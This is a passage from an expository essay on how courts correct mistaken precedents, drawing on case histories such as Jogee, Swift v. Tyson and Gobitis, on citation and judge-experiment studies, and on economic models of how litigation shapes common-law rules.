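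When the House of Lords considered the rule in *Powell and English* in 1997, Lord Hutton described a "strong line of authority" behind it. He agreed that it was illogical to demand less of the accomplice than of the killer but thought that protecting the public from criminal gangs mattered more. According to *Jogee*, he misread one of his main authorities, a case about a pub brawl. He quoted part of what the trial judge had told the jury but left out a later passage saying that only a person who intended serious harm was guilty of murder. Lord Mustill expressed unease about the reasoning, but he did not want to abandon a doctrine that had worked adequately for years, and he joined the others for the sake of clarity. The High Court of Australia had already adopted the rule in 1995.

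Ameen Jogee's case reached the Supreme Court after a friend of his stabbed a man to death in a hallway while Jogee stood outside shouting encouragement. The same five judges heard it together with a Jamaican appeal to the Privy Council. They concluded unanimously that the law had taken a wrong turn and that foresight is only evidence of intention, though sometimes strong evidence. They had a much fuller analysis of the old cases than any earlier court, and they noted that the rule had caused trouble for trial judges and led to many appeals. The prosecution argued, as the baseball clubs had, that any change should come from the legislature. The judges replied that they could correct the doctrine because courts had created it.

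The correction did little for people already in prison. The barristers' magazine *Counsel* reported an estimate that almost 500 people were convicted of murder as secondary parties between 2005 and 2013. *Jogee* did not invalidate their convictions. Anyone whose time to appeal had run out needed exceptional leave, which the Court of Appeal would give only on proof of "substantial injustice". A mistake in the law was not enough alone. The judges feared the effect of reopening every old case whenever a court corrected a misconception. They also reasoned that many juries would have reached the same verdict under the right test. John Crilly was the first prisoner to have a murder conviction quashed under this procedure, in 2018, after more than a decade in prison. Jogee, who had appealed in time, was retried and convicted of manslaughter.

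Some dispute that there was a wrong turn. *The Demise of “Parasitic Accessorial Liability”* (2016) gives a different history, drawing on a wider selection of cases going back to 1553, and its subtitle describes *Jogee* as judicial law reform, "not common law housekeeping". Later in 2016 the High Court of Australia refused to follow *Jogee*, and so did the highest court in Hong Kong, where the rule began. If the critics are right, *Jogee* replaced one defensible rule with another. But the criticism of how the rule spread would still hold, since the judges of 1984 and 1997 did not weigh the older cases and reject them.

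### Swift v. Tyson

The longest-lived of the three began with the Judiciary Act of 1789. Federal courts in the United States can hear disputes between citizens of different states even when no federal law is involved, and the Act required them to decide such disputes by "the laws of the several states". The Supreme Court interpreted "laws" in *Swift v. Tyson* (1842), a case about commercial paper. As the Center for the Study of Federalism's *Erie Railroad Co. v. Tompkins (1938)* (2006) explains, the Court read the word to cover state constitutions, statutes and long-established local customs, but not state judges' decisions on general commercial law. Federal judges could work out the common law on those matters for themselves.

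The country did not get the single commercial law that had been hoped for, because state courts did not adopt the federal view. Each state ended up with two sets of rules, one in its own courts and one in the federal courts. Federal judges also had to decide in each case whether a question was "general" or "local". In *Erie Railroad Co. v. Tompkins* (1938), the U.S. Supreme Court counted nearly a thousand reported decisions on that distinction alone. As early as 1845, two justices objected to how the Court was applying the doctrine, and dissents and hostile articles followed for the rest of the century. Meanwhile, federal judges extended the doctrine from commercial paper to accidents and other subjects. According to EBSCO's *Erie Railroad Co. v. Tompkins*, they often used it, together with other doctrines, to defeat attempts to regulate corporations.

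The doctrine let a Kentucky taxi company avoid Kentucky law. The company wanted the exclusive right to seek passengers at a railway station in the state, but Kentucky's courts would not enforce such a contract. Its owners re-formed it in Tennessee so that it could sue its Kentucky competitor in federal court. The federal courts applied their own view of the common law and enforced the contract, and the Supreme Court agreed in 1928.

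The justices of 1842 had apparently not seen how the 1789 Act was drafted. In 1923 the historian Charles Warren published a study of the original document. The study eventually led the U.S. Supreme Court to conclude that Congress had meant federal courts to follow state law "unwritten as well as written". But the Court still applied *Swift* in the taxi case in 1928, after the study appeared, and the doctrine lasted until 1938.

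The doctrine ended with a case about a railway accident in Pennsylvania. Harry Tompkins was walking on a path beside the tracks at night when something that looked like an open door on a passing train struck him. The railway argued that under Pennsylvania's decisions he was a trespasser, to whom it owed almost no duty of care. The federal courts treated this as a question of general law, and a jury awarded him $30,000. When the railway appealed to the Supreme Court, its lawyers expressly accepted *Swift* and argued that this case fell outside it. The Court overruled *Swift* anyway. Justice Brandeis wrote that the Court would not have been willing to abandon a doctrine so widely used for nearly a century if the only problem had been a misreading of a statute. The Court abandoned it because it had decided that the doctrine was also unconstitutional, since it let federal judges make law that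 the Constitution leaves to the states.

The encyclopedia entry *Erie Railroad Company v. Tompkins* calls the historical evidence for *Erie* "dubious", so *Swift* may have read the Act correctly. The taxi case would still be an embarrassment, whatever Congress meant in 1789. By 1938 the Court had decades of experience with the rule, which nobody could have had in 1842.

### Two errors that courts corrected quickly

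In 1940, in *Minersville School District v. Gobitis*, the US Supreme Court ruled by eight votes to one that a school district could expel two children for refusing to salute the flag. The children were Jehovah's Witnesses and considered the salute idolatry. Attacks on Witnesses followed in many parts of the country. In 1942, in a case about licences for selling religious books, three justices from the majority wrote that they now believed *Gobitis* was wrong. A federal trial court in West Virginia noticed that *Gobitis* had probably lost its majority and declined to follow it. Neuberger's judgment in *Willers v Joyce* forbids English trial judges to do this. The Supreme Court heard the appeal and overruled *Gobitis* in *West Virginia State Board of Education v. Barnette*, three years after deciding it. The six justices in the new majority were the three who had changed their minds, the one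 who had dissented in 1940 and two who had joined the Court since.

In the English example, the House of Lords corrected its mistake after a year. Bernadette Ryan told the police that she had bought a video recorder believing it was stolen, but nobody could prove that it was. A 1981 Act said that a person could be guilty of attempting a crime even if the facts made the crime impossible. In *Anderton v Ryan* (1985) the Lords nevertheless held that she had committed no offence. The academic lawyer Glanville Williams attacked the decision in an article that the judges themselves said was not moderate in tone. In 1986 the Lords overruled *Anderton v Ryan* and upheld the conviction of Pyare Shivpuri, who had thought he was smuggling drugs when the package held a harmless powder. Lord Bridge, who had been in the majority the year before, wrote the leading speech, acknowledged Williams's help and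 said that a serious error was best corrected soon.

Lord Bridge also doubted that anyone could have relied on the old ruling, because it protected only people who believed they were committing a crime. He could not see how such a person could claim to have acted on the belief that he was innocent.

### What separates the two groups

| Ruling | Time until its reversal | What the first court lacked | Who reversed it |
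|---|---|---|---|
| *Swift v. Tyson* (1842) | 96 years | The drafting history of the 1789 Act, and experience of the rule | The same court, unasked |
| *Federal Baseball* (1922) | 76 years, and only in part | A full record of the reserve system, and broadcasting | Congress, after an arbitrator |
| *Chan Wing-Siu* (1984) | 31 years | Most of the earlier English cases | The Supreme Court and the Privy Council |
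| *Gobitis* (1940) | 3 years | Sight of what followed | The same court, with two new members |
| *Anderton v Ryan* (1985) | 1 year | Nothing it could not have read in the Act | The same court |

Neither criticism nor the type of law separates the quick corrections from the slow ones. Williams's article may have hastened the end of *Anderton v Ryan*, but *Swift* lasted more than ninety years despite critics on the Supreme Court itself. American courts say they are slower to revisit their reading of a statute than of the Constitution, because Congress can amend a statute. That fits the baseball rulings and *Gobitis*, but the Lords took only a year to change their reading of the 1981 Act.

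The number of people and later rulings that depend on a decision better explains whether it lasts. By 1953 the baseball clubs could point to thirty years of contracts, which the Court accepted as a reason to keep the ruling that had not existed in 1923. Nobody could rely on *Anderton v Ryan*, and schools that had been expelling Jehovah's Witnesses could simply stop once the ruling that allowed this was overruled. Bell's idea of embeddedness describes this dependence, which explains why a ruling becomes harder to correct over time even as evidence of the error grows.

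Reliance on the rule does not explain why joint enterprise lasted, because robbers don't plan their crimes around the law of accomplices. Instead, decisions supporting the rule had accumulated. By 1997 Lord Hutton could cite a series of them, though few of the judges involved had examined the rule afresh. In 1986, by contrast, the Lords had only one decision to reconsider, and the person best placed to explain it was on the panel. Douglas was also well placed to explain *Toolson* when the court decided *Flood*, but nineteen years had passed, and most of the colleagues who had joined him in *Toolson* were gone.

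It also mattered whether the judges could leave the problem to someone else. The justices in *Flood* left it to Congress, which could in turn leave it to them. In *Barnette* the children's claim rested on the Constitution, so no ordinary statute could have settled it permanently.

Five cases cannot show how much each of these factors matters, and cause and effect are hard to separate. No later rulings came to depend on *Anderton v Ryan*, partly because the Lords overruled it so soon. The cases are also famous because they are extreme. Lawyers remember *Swift* because it lasted for almost a century before it was overruled. They are much less likely to remember a doubtful ruling that a court distinguished after ten years and nobody mentioned again, and they may not recognise a ruling as a mistake if it has never been overruled. A better test would follow a single legal question through many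 courts, as economists have done with the economic loss rule, which limits lawsuits over purely financial harm.

### What citations can measure

Citations offer a broader sample. William Landes and Richard Posner, in *Legal Precedent* (1976), treated decided cases as capital that loses value as conditions change. They estimated the rate of loss from the ages of the cases that federal courts cited, and found that Supreme Court rulings lost value more slowly than those of the appeal courts. Ryan Black and James Spriggs, in *The Citation and Depreciation of U.S. Supreme Court Precedent* (2013), tracked individual Supreme Court opinions and found that citations to them fell by more than 80% between their first and twentieth years, both in the Supreme Court and in the federal appeal courts. If citations fell by the same percentage each year, they would halve about every seven or eight years.

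This suggests that most early rulings soon stop mattering, but a court may also stop citing a ruling that still matters. It may have abandoned the rule, or people may have stopped bringing that kind of dispute, or it may have absorbed the rule so completely that it cites a newer case restating it. If the appeal court of 1955 had restated the clock ruling before distinguishing it, lawyers in 1970 might well have cited only the later judgment, even though buyers still bore the loss because of the 1930 decision. An old ruling that many others depend on may therefore be rarely cited but very hard to remove. A ruling can also be overruled while it is still well known. *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 ruling on the President's power to dismiss members of independent agencies, was still among the best-known American precedents when the Supreme Court overruled it in 2026.

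Citations also depend on which cases judges happen to find. *A Randomized Field Experiment on Wikipedia's Influence on Judges' Legal Reasoning* (2022) describes an experiment in which law students wrote Wikipedia articles about decided cases. Judges cited the cases with articles more often, and the wording of the articles influenced the judges' opinions. The articles did not change the law or the merits of any ruling, so a citation count partly measures how easy a case is to look up.

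Rulings from American slavery cases have remained in use long after a constitutional amendment abolished slavery in 1865. Justin Simard, in *Citing Slavery* (2020), found that modern judges still cite cases about enslaved people as good law on contracts, property, evidence, procedure and other subjects. Most of these judges do not mention that the cases involved slavery or consider whether that makes them less persuasive. A dispute over the sale of a human being may have produced a general statement about warranties, which a later court can apply to the sale of a horse or a house.

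The statements may still be right. A point about when a warranty binds a seller might be sound whatever the seller was selling. But a court that developed it in disputes over slave sales had particular buyers and sellers in mind, and that may have shaped the rule, as Schauer argues about first cases generally. A judge who does not know where the rule came from will not think to check whether it did.

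### An experiment with judges

In *Are There Common/Civil Law Differences and Precedent Effects in Judging*, Spamann, Klöhn and colleagues (2020) directly tested whether a precedent changes what judges decide. They recruited 299 serving judges from Argentina, Brazil, China, France, Germany, India and the United States. Each spent up to 55 minutes on an appeal, adapted from a real case at an international tribunal, by a military leader convicted of aiding war crimes in the former Yugoslavia. The judges had arguments from both sides, the trial judgment, the tribunal's statute and one earlier decision by its appeals chamber. They decided whether to uphold the conviction, gave brief reasons and then chose a prison sentence.

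A computer assigned each judge one of three precedents at random. One supported the conviction and set out its reasons at length. Another contained a definition that would have cleared the defendant, but only in passing. The third was a disguised version of the tribunal's actual ruling in the same case, which had acquitted him, so it was about as close a precedent as possible. The researchers also varied two things that should not have affected the verdict. Some judges read about a regretful, conciliatory defendant and others about a hateful nationalist, and the example used to explain sentencing mentioned 10, 25 or 40 years.

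The precedent had a barely detectable effect. The estimated effects of the defendant's character and the sentencing example were larger, and the statistical analysis ruled out a precedent effect much bigger than either. The published version, *Judges in the Lab* (2021), has "No Precedent Effects" in its title. The American judges took part first, before the researchers added the disguised ruling, and their results were published separately in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought* (Spamann and Klöhn 2016). A weak precedent had no detectable effect on those judges, but the rates at which they upheld the two defendants' convictions differed by 45 percent. In their written reasons, the judges discussed the precedent but never mentioned the defendant's character.

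The Chinese judges responded quite differently. *Precedent and Chinese Judges* (Liu, Klöhn and Spamann, 2019) reported that, among 48 judges, 60% of those given the strong precedent for acquittal reversed the conviction, compared with 14% and 18% of those given the other two precedents. China's highest court forbids judges to cite earlier decisions, apart from a small set of official "Guiding Cases", yet most of these judges read the precedent before the statute, and only 29% mentioned it in their reasons. Only about sixteen judges were given each precedent, and when researchers look at seven countries separately, one may stand out by chance. If the effect is real, the combined result implies that it was weak or absent in most of the other countries. The American and Chinese results also show that citation counts can mislead in both directions, since American judges cited a precedent that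 had no visible effect on their decisions, while Chinese judges often left out one that did.

The experiment does not imply that precedent has no effect in court, because the judges worked alone on an unfamiliar body of law for under an hour, and nobody would go to prison or bring an appeal because of what they decided. Spamann and colleagues partly answer this by citing a later experiment with an ordinary domestic case, which also found no strong effect of the law. But the precedent in their study was a single recent decision, with no later cases built on it and no one who had arranged their affairs around it, so it resembled *Anderton v Ryan* in 1986 much more than *Federal Baseball* in 1972. If a ruling is easiest to set aside while it is new, we would expect judges to treat this one as freely as they did.

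The precedent was also horizontal, meaning that it came from the same appeals chamber in which the judges were imagining themselves to sit. By contrast, as the UK Supreme Court (2016) noted in its press summary, the trial judges in *Jogee* and the Jamaican appeal were bound by *Chan Wing-Siu* and *Powell and English*, so they had to direct their juries on the mistaken rule whatever they thought of it.

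## Does ordinary litigation correct bad rulings without anyone planning it?

Judges or legislators had to decide to abandon the rulings on accomplices, flag salutes and baseball players' contracts. Some economists have argued that bad rules also tend to disappear without anyone planning it, because of how people choose which disputes to take to court. This idea began with a claim made in the 1970s by Richard Posner, a law professor who later became a federal appeals judge, that the common law is economically efficient. This means that its rules tend to minimize the total cost of harm and of preventing it. Posner assumed that judges like making efficient decisions and have few other motives. Rubin (1998) points out in *Judge Made Law* that the claim lacked a mechanism, and economists devised evolutionary models of the law to supply one.

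In the economists' models, a "bad" rule is an inefficient one. Such a rule need not be wrong in law, as Kagan's opinion in the Spider-Man case illustrates.

### Why people might challenge bad rules more often

Paul Rubin and George Priest published the main versions of the argument separately in 1977. Depoorter and Rubin explain how the two versions differ in *Judge-Made Law and the Common Law Process*. Rubin's version concerns parties who expect to face the same legal question again. Suppose depots have become cheap but the clock ruling still stands, so buyers bear the loss when thieves take parcels. A hotel chain orders linen from dozens of suppliers. The suppliers choose the carrier, so the chain has no contract with it and cannot bargain in advance over stolen parcels. Over the next ten years, thieves will take £50,000 of linen from the chain's doorsteps. The carrier could prevent this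 by spending £10,000 on depots, but the thefts cost it nothing.

When a parcel disappears, the chain can sue and ask the court to overrule the clock ruling. Suppose both sides put the chain's chance of success at 10%. Leaving aside the parcel itself, that chance is worth £5,000 to the chain but costs the carrier only £1,000. The carrier will offer enough to settle only if the two sides would together spend more than £4,000 on lawyers. Otherwise, the case goes to court.

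Suppose the court has already changed the rule and the carrier wants the old one back. A 10% chance of getting it is worth £1,000 to the carrier but costs the chain an expected £5,000, so the chain will pay the carrier to settle. The efficient rule then survives because no court reconsiders it.

Priest's version does not depend on parties having an interest in future cases. An inefficient rule imposes larger losses than an efficient one, so more is at stake in each dispute under it, which makes people more willing to go to court. Neither version requires judges to prefer good rules, or even to recognise them. Even if courts changed rules at random, they would get more opportunities to change the bad ones.

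### How long random correction takes

Suppose that a legal question has one good rule and one bad rule. In any year, someone litigates the rule in force with probability 0.3 if it is bad and 0.1 if it is good. Each case switches the rule with probability *r*, whichever rule is in force. Deference to precedent determines *r*. If one case in ten reaches a court with the power to overrule, and that court overrules one time in ten, *r* is 0.01.

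A bad rule then becomes good with probability 0.3*r* each year, and a good rule becomes bad with probability 0.1*r*. In the long run the two flows balance, which happens when the share of bad rules is

0.1*r* / (0.1*r* + 0.3*r*) = 25%.

The *r* cancels, so strong and weak deference lead to the same long-run share of bad rules. If people litigated good and bad rules equally often, half the rules would be bad, so selective litigation improves the law. But it never removes all the bad rules, because good ones are sometimes litigated too.

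Deference does affect how long the first ruling matters. The gap between the current chance that the rule is bad and its long-run value of 25% shrinks by a fraction 0.4*r* each year.

| Chance *r* that a case changes the rule | Time until half the effect of the starting point is gone | Chance that a rule that began bad is bad after 50 years | The same after 100 years | Chance that a rule that began good is bad after 100 years |
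|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | about 34 years | 52% | 35% | 22% |
| 0.01 | about 173 years | 86% | 75% | 8% |

With *r* at 0.01, the long run is too far away to help anyone the first ruling affects. As the last column shows, strong deference also protects good first rulings. Because the courts in this example change rules at random, litigation makes the law worse on average if fewer than a quarter of the first rulings were bad. A court that gets nine in ten first rulings right would therefore do better to resist change than to allow it at random.

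Thomas Miceli reached a similar conclusion in 2009 with a model that includes biased judges. As Depoorter and Rubin report, he found that precedent changes the rate at which the law evolves but not its direction. He also found that bias outweighs selective litigation if the fraction of judges biased against the efficient rule exceeds the probability that a litigated case involves an inefficient one. In the example above, if half the rules are bad, three quarters of the lawsuits concern bad rules, so the law would get worse only if more than three quarters of the judges preferred bad rules. Once the share of bad rules has fallen to a quarter, only half the lawsuits concern bad rules, and a bare majority of such judges would push the share up again.

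The example makes strong deference look better than it is, partly because it keeps the litigation rates fixed while *r* varies. In Rubin's argument, people sue because they might win. If the hotel chain's chance of success falls from 10% to 1%, the difference between what it expects to gain from the case and what the carrier expects to lose falls from £4,000 to £400. Almost any lawsuit costs more than that, so the parties would settle, and a court that almost never overrules might never be asked to.

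The example also assumes that a failed challenge has no effect. William Landes and Posner pointed out in 1979 that a case can strengthen a precedent as well as overturn it. Suppose the first challenge to a bad rule has a 5% chance of success, and each failure cuts the next challenger's chance by a tenth. The rule then has about a 60% chance of surviving every challenge. If the chance stayed at 5%, the rule would eventually fall. The baseball exemption was strengthened in this way when the Supreme Court reaffirmed it in 1953. Ben Depoorter has argued that a defeat in court can still help indirectly, because publicity about a sympathetic loser may press the legislature to act.

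### Which disputes reach a court

Gillian Hadfield, in *Biases in the Evolution of Legal Rules* (1992), objected that courts see a small, biased sample of possible disputes. A judge who hears a parcel case in 1990 hears from a buyer who lost something worth suing over, but not from buyers who accepted the loss or gave up ordering by post, or from carriers whose depots prevented any theft. The rule in force also affects the sample. Once lawyers tell buyers that ordinary claims will fail, those who still sue will mostly have unusual cases, and the court may learn a lot about parcels left in the rain but little about doorstep theft.

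The objection hardly weakens the argument in its purest form, which assumes indifferent judges, because such judges learn nothing from the cases anyway. But in the example above, indifferent judges leave a quarter of the rules bad. To do better, courts have to tell good rules from bad, and a skewed sample of cases makes that harder.

The sample also depends on who can afford to sue. Rubin's mechanism works for the hotel chain because the chain expects many more thefts. A person who has lost one clock has almost no interest in the rule for future clocks, while the carrier has an interest in every case. Depoorter and Rubin cite work going back to the 1970s on the advantages that repeat players have in court, and on how the law's development depends on which groups can organise. If thousands of scattered buyers bear the cost of a bad rule and three carriers bear the cost of the good one, the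 litigation rates in the example might be reversed, to 0.1 a year for the bad rule and 0.3 for the good one. Three quarters of the rules would then be bad in the long run.

Several other kinds of selection push the law in particular directions. Plaintiffs can often choose where to sue, and they avoid bringing doubtful claims before judges who are likely to reject them. Vincy Fon and Francesco Parisi argued in 2003 that sympathetic judges therefore get more chances to make new law, so the law drifts towards plaintiffs. Rubin himself later described injury lawyers as a group with a lasting stake in expanding liability and no comparably organised opponent. In Keith Hylton's model, better-informed parties also influence the law. Doctors who know they were careless settle, while those who know they were careful go to trial, so courts hear mostly from careful doctors and the law becomes more precise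 about what careful practice is. Hylton's effect probably improves the law, while the other two may or may not.

Selection can also harden the law under jurisprudence constante, where no single ruling binds. Fon, Parisi and Depoorter (2005) considered plaintiffs who have much more to gain from a new kind of claim than defendants have to lose. Such plaintiffs will sue even when their chances are small, so they usually lose, and their losses can accumulate into a settled line of rulings against the claim. A few early wins could instead lead to a settled line in its favor.

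Litigation over a bad rule does not always challenge the rule. Lawyers who argued over whether a question was "general" or "local" took *Swift* for granted. The doctrine produced a great many unnecessary disputes, as Priest would predict, but it still lasted almost a century.

### Biased judges who distinguish

Rubin and Priest say little about how judges decide. The economists Nicola Gennaioli and Andrei Shleifer focus on judges, and assume that they have biases and that changing the law takes effort. Their results depend heavily on whether judges distinguish precedents or overrule them.

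Gennaioli and Shleifer (2007), in *The Evolution of Common Law*, studied distinguishing through a dispute about an unleashed dog that bit someone. The two facts that matter are how aggressive the dog is and how quietly the victim behaved, each measured from 0 to 1. A very peaceful dog scores 0 on the first, and a victim who provoked the dog outrageously scores 0 on the second. A leash is worth its cost if the two scores add up to 1 or more, so an efficient rule would make the owner pay in exactly those cases.

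At the first trial, only the dog's aggressiveness comes up. The judge sets a threshold, and owners of dogs above it must pay. Because this rule ignores the victim's behaviour, it will mistakenly make some owners pay when a leash was not worth its cost and excuse others when it was. Judges dislike both mistakes but disagree about which is worse. If the two are equally harmful, an unbiased judge sets the threshold at 0.5, and the rule gives the inefficient result in 25% of cases. A judge who thinks that wrongly excusing an owner is four times as bad as wrongly making one pay will set the threshold at 0.2, and the rule will be inefficient in 34% of cases. A judge with the opposite bias will set it at 0.8, and the rule will also be inefficient in 34% of cases.

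Later, a dog bites a man who kicked it. The judge in this case may distinguish the precedent by also considering the victim's behaviour. She has to respect the original threshold, but she can decide how quiet a victim must have been to win, with one standard for dogs below that threshold and another for dogs above it. If the original threshold was 0.2, an unbiased judge will require a quietness score of at least 0.9 from victims of dogs below it and 0.4 from victims of dogs above it. The model's assumptions imply the following error rates.

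| Second judge | First judge unbiased (threshold 0.5) | First judge biased (threshold 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody distinguishes | 25% | 34% |
| Unbiased | 12.5% | 17% |
| Biased in either direction, as strongly as the first | 17% | 23% |

Even a biased second judge reduces the number of errors here, because she adds a relevant fact that the first court did not consider. Gennaioli and Shleifer's general result, which they call the Cardozo theorem, is that legal change is beneficial on average even when judges pursue personal agendas, because it cancels out their biases and makes the law more precise. Benjamin Cardozo, who wrote the 1916 decision about the car with the defective wheel, had argued that the eccentricities of judges balance one another.

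The first judge's bias still affects the law even when the second judge is unbiased. The law then errs in 17% of cases if the first judge was biased and in 12.5% if he was not. The second judge can correct for the threshold of 0.2 but cannot remove it, and if no further relevant facts exist, later judges who distinguish cannot remove it either. *The Evolution of Precedent* (Gennaioli and Shleifer, 2005) adds that the order in which facts enter the law matters even without bias, because the best rule a judge can set for one fact may be a poor starting point for a rule that covers two.

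The theorem also requires that the new fact be relevant and that changing the law not be too burdensome. A simpler story from the 2005 paper shows why. The only dogs are pit bulls and golden retrievers. Pit bulls are so dangerous that their owners should always pay, while owners of retrievers should pay unless the victim provoked the dog. A judge who hates dogs decides the first case, about an unprovoked retriever, and holds that every owner must pay. Then a retriever bites a man who kicked it. A judge who cares about efficiency would excuse only the owners of provoked retrievers. A judge who thinks that dogs bite only people who deserve it would excuse the owners of all provoked dogs, including pit bulls, and that could be worse than the original rule. A judge who shares the first judge's hatred of dogs would entrench the bad rule by saying that he has considered provocation and declaring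 it irrelevant.

If distinguishing a precedent takes effort, a judge who cares about efficiency may decide that excusing a few retriever owners isn't worth the trouble, while a judge who loves dogs dislikes the rule enough to distinguish it anyway. This produces the wrong changes to the law.

### Biased judges who overrule

*Overruling and the Instability of Law* (Gennaioli and Shleifer, 2007) still uses dog-bite cases and biased judges, but lets each judge replace the old threshold with her own. The rule never depends on the victim's behaviour. Overruling takes the same effort whether the change is large or small, so a judge overrules only if the current threshold is far enough from the one she prefers.

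Suppose that a third of the judges prefer a threshold of 0.2, a third 0.5 and a third 0.8. If judges overrule only when the current threshold is at least 0.7 from the one they prefer, nobody ever overrules and the first ruling lasts forever. If a distance of 0.5 is enough, judges at the two extremes overrule each other, and the law swings between 0.2 and 0.8 indefinitely. The exception is when an unbiased judge, who prefers 0.5, decides the first case, because 0.5 is then permanent. If a distance of 0.2 is enough, every judge overrules every judge with a different view.

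The average error rate is 31% in all three situations. Biased judges overrule unbiased rules as readily as unbiased judges overrule biased ones, so corrections and new errors cancel out. Gennaioli and Shleifer conclude that frequent overruling gives no better law on average than never overruling. They think there may be reason to prefer no change, because a stable rule lets people plan. In their model, the law is certain to reach the efficient rule only if every judge is unbiased.

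They allow one main exception, which is that unbiased judges may find it easier to overrule, perhaps because abler judges are both less biased and better respected by their colleagues. Suppose unbiased judges overrule a threshold that is 0.25 away from the one they prefer, while biased judges do so only at 0.4. An unbiased judge will then replace either extreme threshold with 0.5, and no biased judge will change it back, so the law settles on the best threshold available. This fails if the biased judges are extreme enough, because a judge who prefers 0.05 is 0.45 away from the efficient rule and will overrule it. The most biased judges may also be the most eager to overrule. Political scientists have found that the US Supreme Court tends to overrule precedents that conflict with its political leaning, and that justices at the extremes are more likely than centrists to vote against a precedent.

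Selective litigation does not correct the law in this model, contrary to Rubin and Priest, because litigants know which way the current appeal court leans. A dog owner who has lost under an efficient rule will appeal if the court favours dog owners, and someone who has lost under an inefficient rule won't appeal if the court favours that rule. Litigants consider the judges as well as the rule, so efficient and inefficient rules are challenged about equally often. Because someone always appeals when the court is sympathetic, the law swings as much as it would if overruling were no burden to judges.

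Gennaioli and Shleifer accept Rubin's argument that litigants who care about the future would attack inefficient rules harder. But they reply that if the law keeps changing, a victory will not last long, so litigants have less reason to pay for it. The strength of this reply therefore depends on how divided and how predictable the judges are. It seems strongest for a politically split supreme court and weakest for a commercial question where nobody could guess a judge's view.

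### When large changes cost more than small ones

Giacomo Ponzetto and Patricio Fernandez reached a more favourable result in 2008, when they compared case law with legislation. In *Stare Decisis* (2010), they identified the assumption that explains the difference. In Gennaioli and Shleifer's model, overruling takes a judge the same effort however far she moves the rule, so once she decides to act, she moves it all the way to her own ideal. Fernandez and Ponzetto assume that the effort grows with the size of the change, because a judge has to write an opinion that presents her decision as consistent with precedent, and a bigger departure is harder to justify. Each judge therefore moves the rule only part of the way.

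Suppose that the effort of justifying a change leads each judge to move the threshold only a fifth of the way towards her ideal. The first ruling sets it at 0.2. If the next judge prefers 0.8, she moves it to 0.32, and an unbiased judge after her moves it to about 0.36. The threshold always reflects every past judge's view, with the most recent counting most. The first ruling's influence falls by a fifth with each later ruling, so about half of it is gone after three judges. With the same mix of judges as before, the threshold eventually stays fairly close to 0.5, and the average error rate is about 26%, compared with 31% when each judge could move the threshold all the way to her ideal.

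This result holds only if the judges' biases balance. If half of them preferred 0.2 and the rest preferred 0.5, the law would hover around 0.35. Gradual change protects against the views of one unusual judge, but it does not help if the whole bench leans the same way. Selective litigation plays a smaller part than it does for Rubin and Priest. Fernandez and Ponzetto find that the law approaches the efficient rule faster if people litigate bad rules more often. If they litigate good rules more often, the law still approaches it, but more slowly.

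Gennaioli and Shleifer's paper on overruling had already considered a burden on judges that grows with the size of the change they make, and found the same gradual process. They counted it as another failure, because the law never settles on the efficient rule unless every judge is unbiased. Fernandez and Ponzetto count it as a success because the law stays near that rule. The two pairs therefore disagree partly about how judges behave and partly about what counts as good enough. Gennaioli and Shleifer also note that if judges face a fixed burden as well, the first ruling becomes more likely to last forever, since a judge who can make only a small change may not find it worthwhile.

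Fernandez and Ponzetto offer the history of product liability in the United States as evidence of gradual change. An 1852 New York case made manufacturers liable for mislabelled poison, and Cardozo built on it in 1916. In California, a 1944 concurrence and a 1962 decision then moved the law towards liability without carelessness. Judges presented many of these steps as applications of older principles. Courts also made separate exceptions for soap, hair dye, dog food and fish food. But one well-known line of cases cannot show that courts usually change the law gradually. *Barnette* completely reversed the flag-salute ruling, and in 1986 the House of Lords did the same to its own ruling on impossible attempts. A cost that rises with the size of the departure from precedent seems to better fit judges who distinguish cases, and a fixed cost seems to better fit a top court that overrules openly.

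The exceptions for soap and dog food also reveal a weakness in the Cardozo theorem, which assumes that the new fact is relevant. Fernandez and Ponzetto examined what would happen if judges had to respect the old threshold strictly but could distinguish on a fact with no bearing on efficiency, such as the colour of the dog's collar. No judge would want to add such a distinction for its own sake, but a strongly biased judge could use it to make every owner pay, or none, whatever the collar. Later judges would have to respect the new rule too, so they could not make liability depend on the dog's aggressiveness again. If judges are polarised enough and distinguishing takes little enough effort, this is certain to happen eventually, and the law ends up more extreme than any judge wanted. Since real case law rarely looks like this, Fernandez and Ponzetto infer that courts do not treat old holdings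 so strictly.

They also looked at analogies between areas of law. In 1896 New York's highest court held a steamboat company liable for a passenger's loss under the strict rule for innkeepers, reasoning that a steamer was in effect a floating inn. If judges have to justify a change in the law of steamboats against the law of inns as well, each rule becomes steadier because more judges have had a say in it, but the two rules also move closer together. Where the best rules for the two areas differ, both end up with a compromise, and the distortion can approach half the difference between the best rules. Further litigation does not remove the distortion, because every new judge has to justify changes against both areas too.

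### The economic loss rule

The models differ on whether the common law should settle down, and *The Evolution of a Legal Rule* (Niblett, Posner and Shleifer, 2010) tests the question on real cases. Posner's claim had started the debate, and Shleifer had helped build the sceptical models. The paper follows the economic loss rule, under which a person who has suffered only financial harm generally has to rely on a contract and cannot sue for negligence. For example, if a new house has cracked foundations but nobody is hurt, the rule may stop the owner from suing an engineer with whom she had no contract.

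Niblett and colleagues studied 461 state appeal court decisions in construction disputes between 1970 and 2005. They found that the law did not settle on a stable rule and evolved differently in different states. Its path depended partly on which legal claims plaintiffs chose to make and on the parties' relative economic power. Both influences fit the criticism that the parties who reach court shape the law for reasons that have little to do with which rule is best. Fernandez and Ponzetto cite the same area of law for distinctions with a doubtful economic basis, such as a Rhode Island court's 1999 decision to treat commercial plaintiffs differently from homeowners.

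This counts against the strong version of Posner's claim, in which each state's courts find the efficient rule and keep it, but it counts less against weaker versions. In the two-state example, rules keep changing forever even though most are good, and in Fernandez and Ponzetto's model the law keeps moving around the efficient rule without settling on it. Those models predict a tendency, and thirty-five years is a short time to see one. If one case in twenty changed the rule and litigation rates were like those in the example, half the effect of each state's starting point would remain at the end of the study.

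The states might also have had good reasons to differ, such as different building industries or insurance markets, so their failure to converge doesn't prove that any particular state had a bad rule. The study also covers only one rule in one industry, where parties can often protect themselves by contract and so may have less reason to spend money on correcting the courts.

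## When do courts overrule, and why do they hold back?

In Gennaioli and Shleifer's model, a judge overrules a precedent whenever it is far enough from the rule she prefers. Top courts are usually more restrained, and from 1898 to 1966 the House of Lords would not overrule itself at all.

### The House of Lords before and after 1966

In 1898 a London tram company asked the House of Lords to reconsider a ruling from four years earlier on how much a local authority had to pay to take over a tramway. The Lords held in *London Tramways* that their own past rulings bound them, so only Parliament could undo their mistakes. Lord Halsbury accepted that this might cause hardship in particular cases, but he preferred that to the "disastrous inconvenience" of letting people reargue every question.

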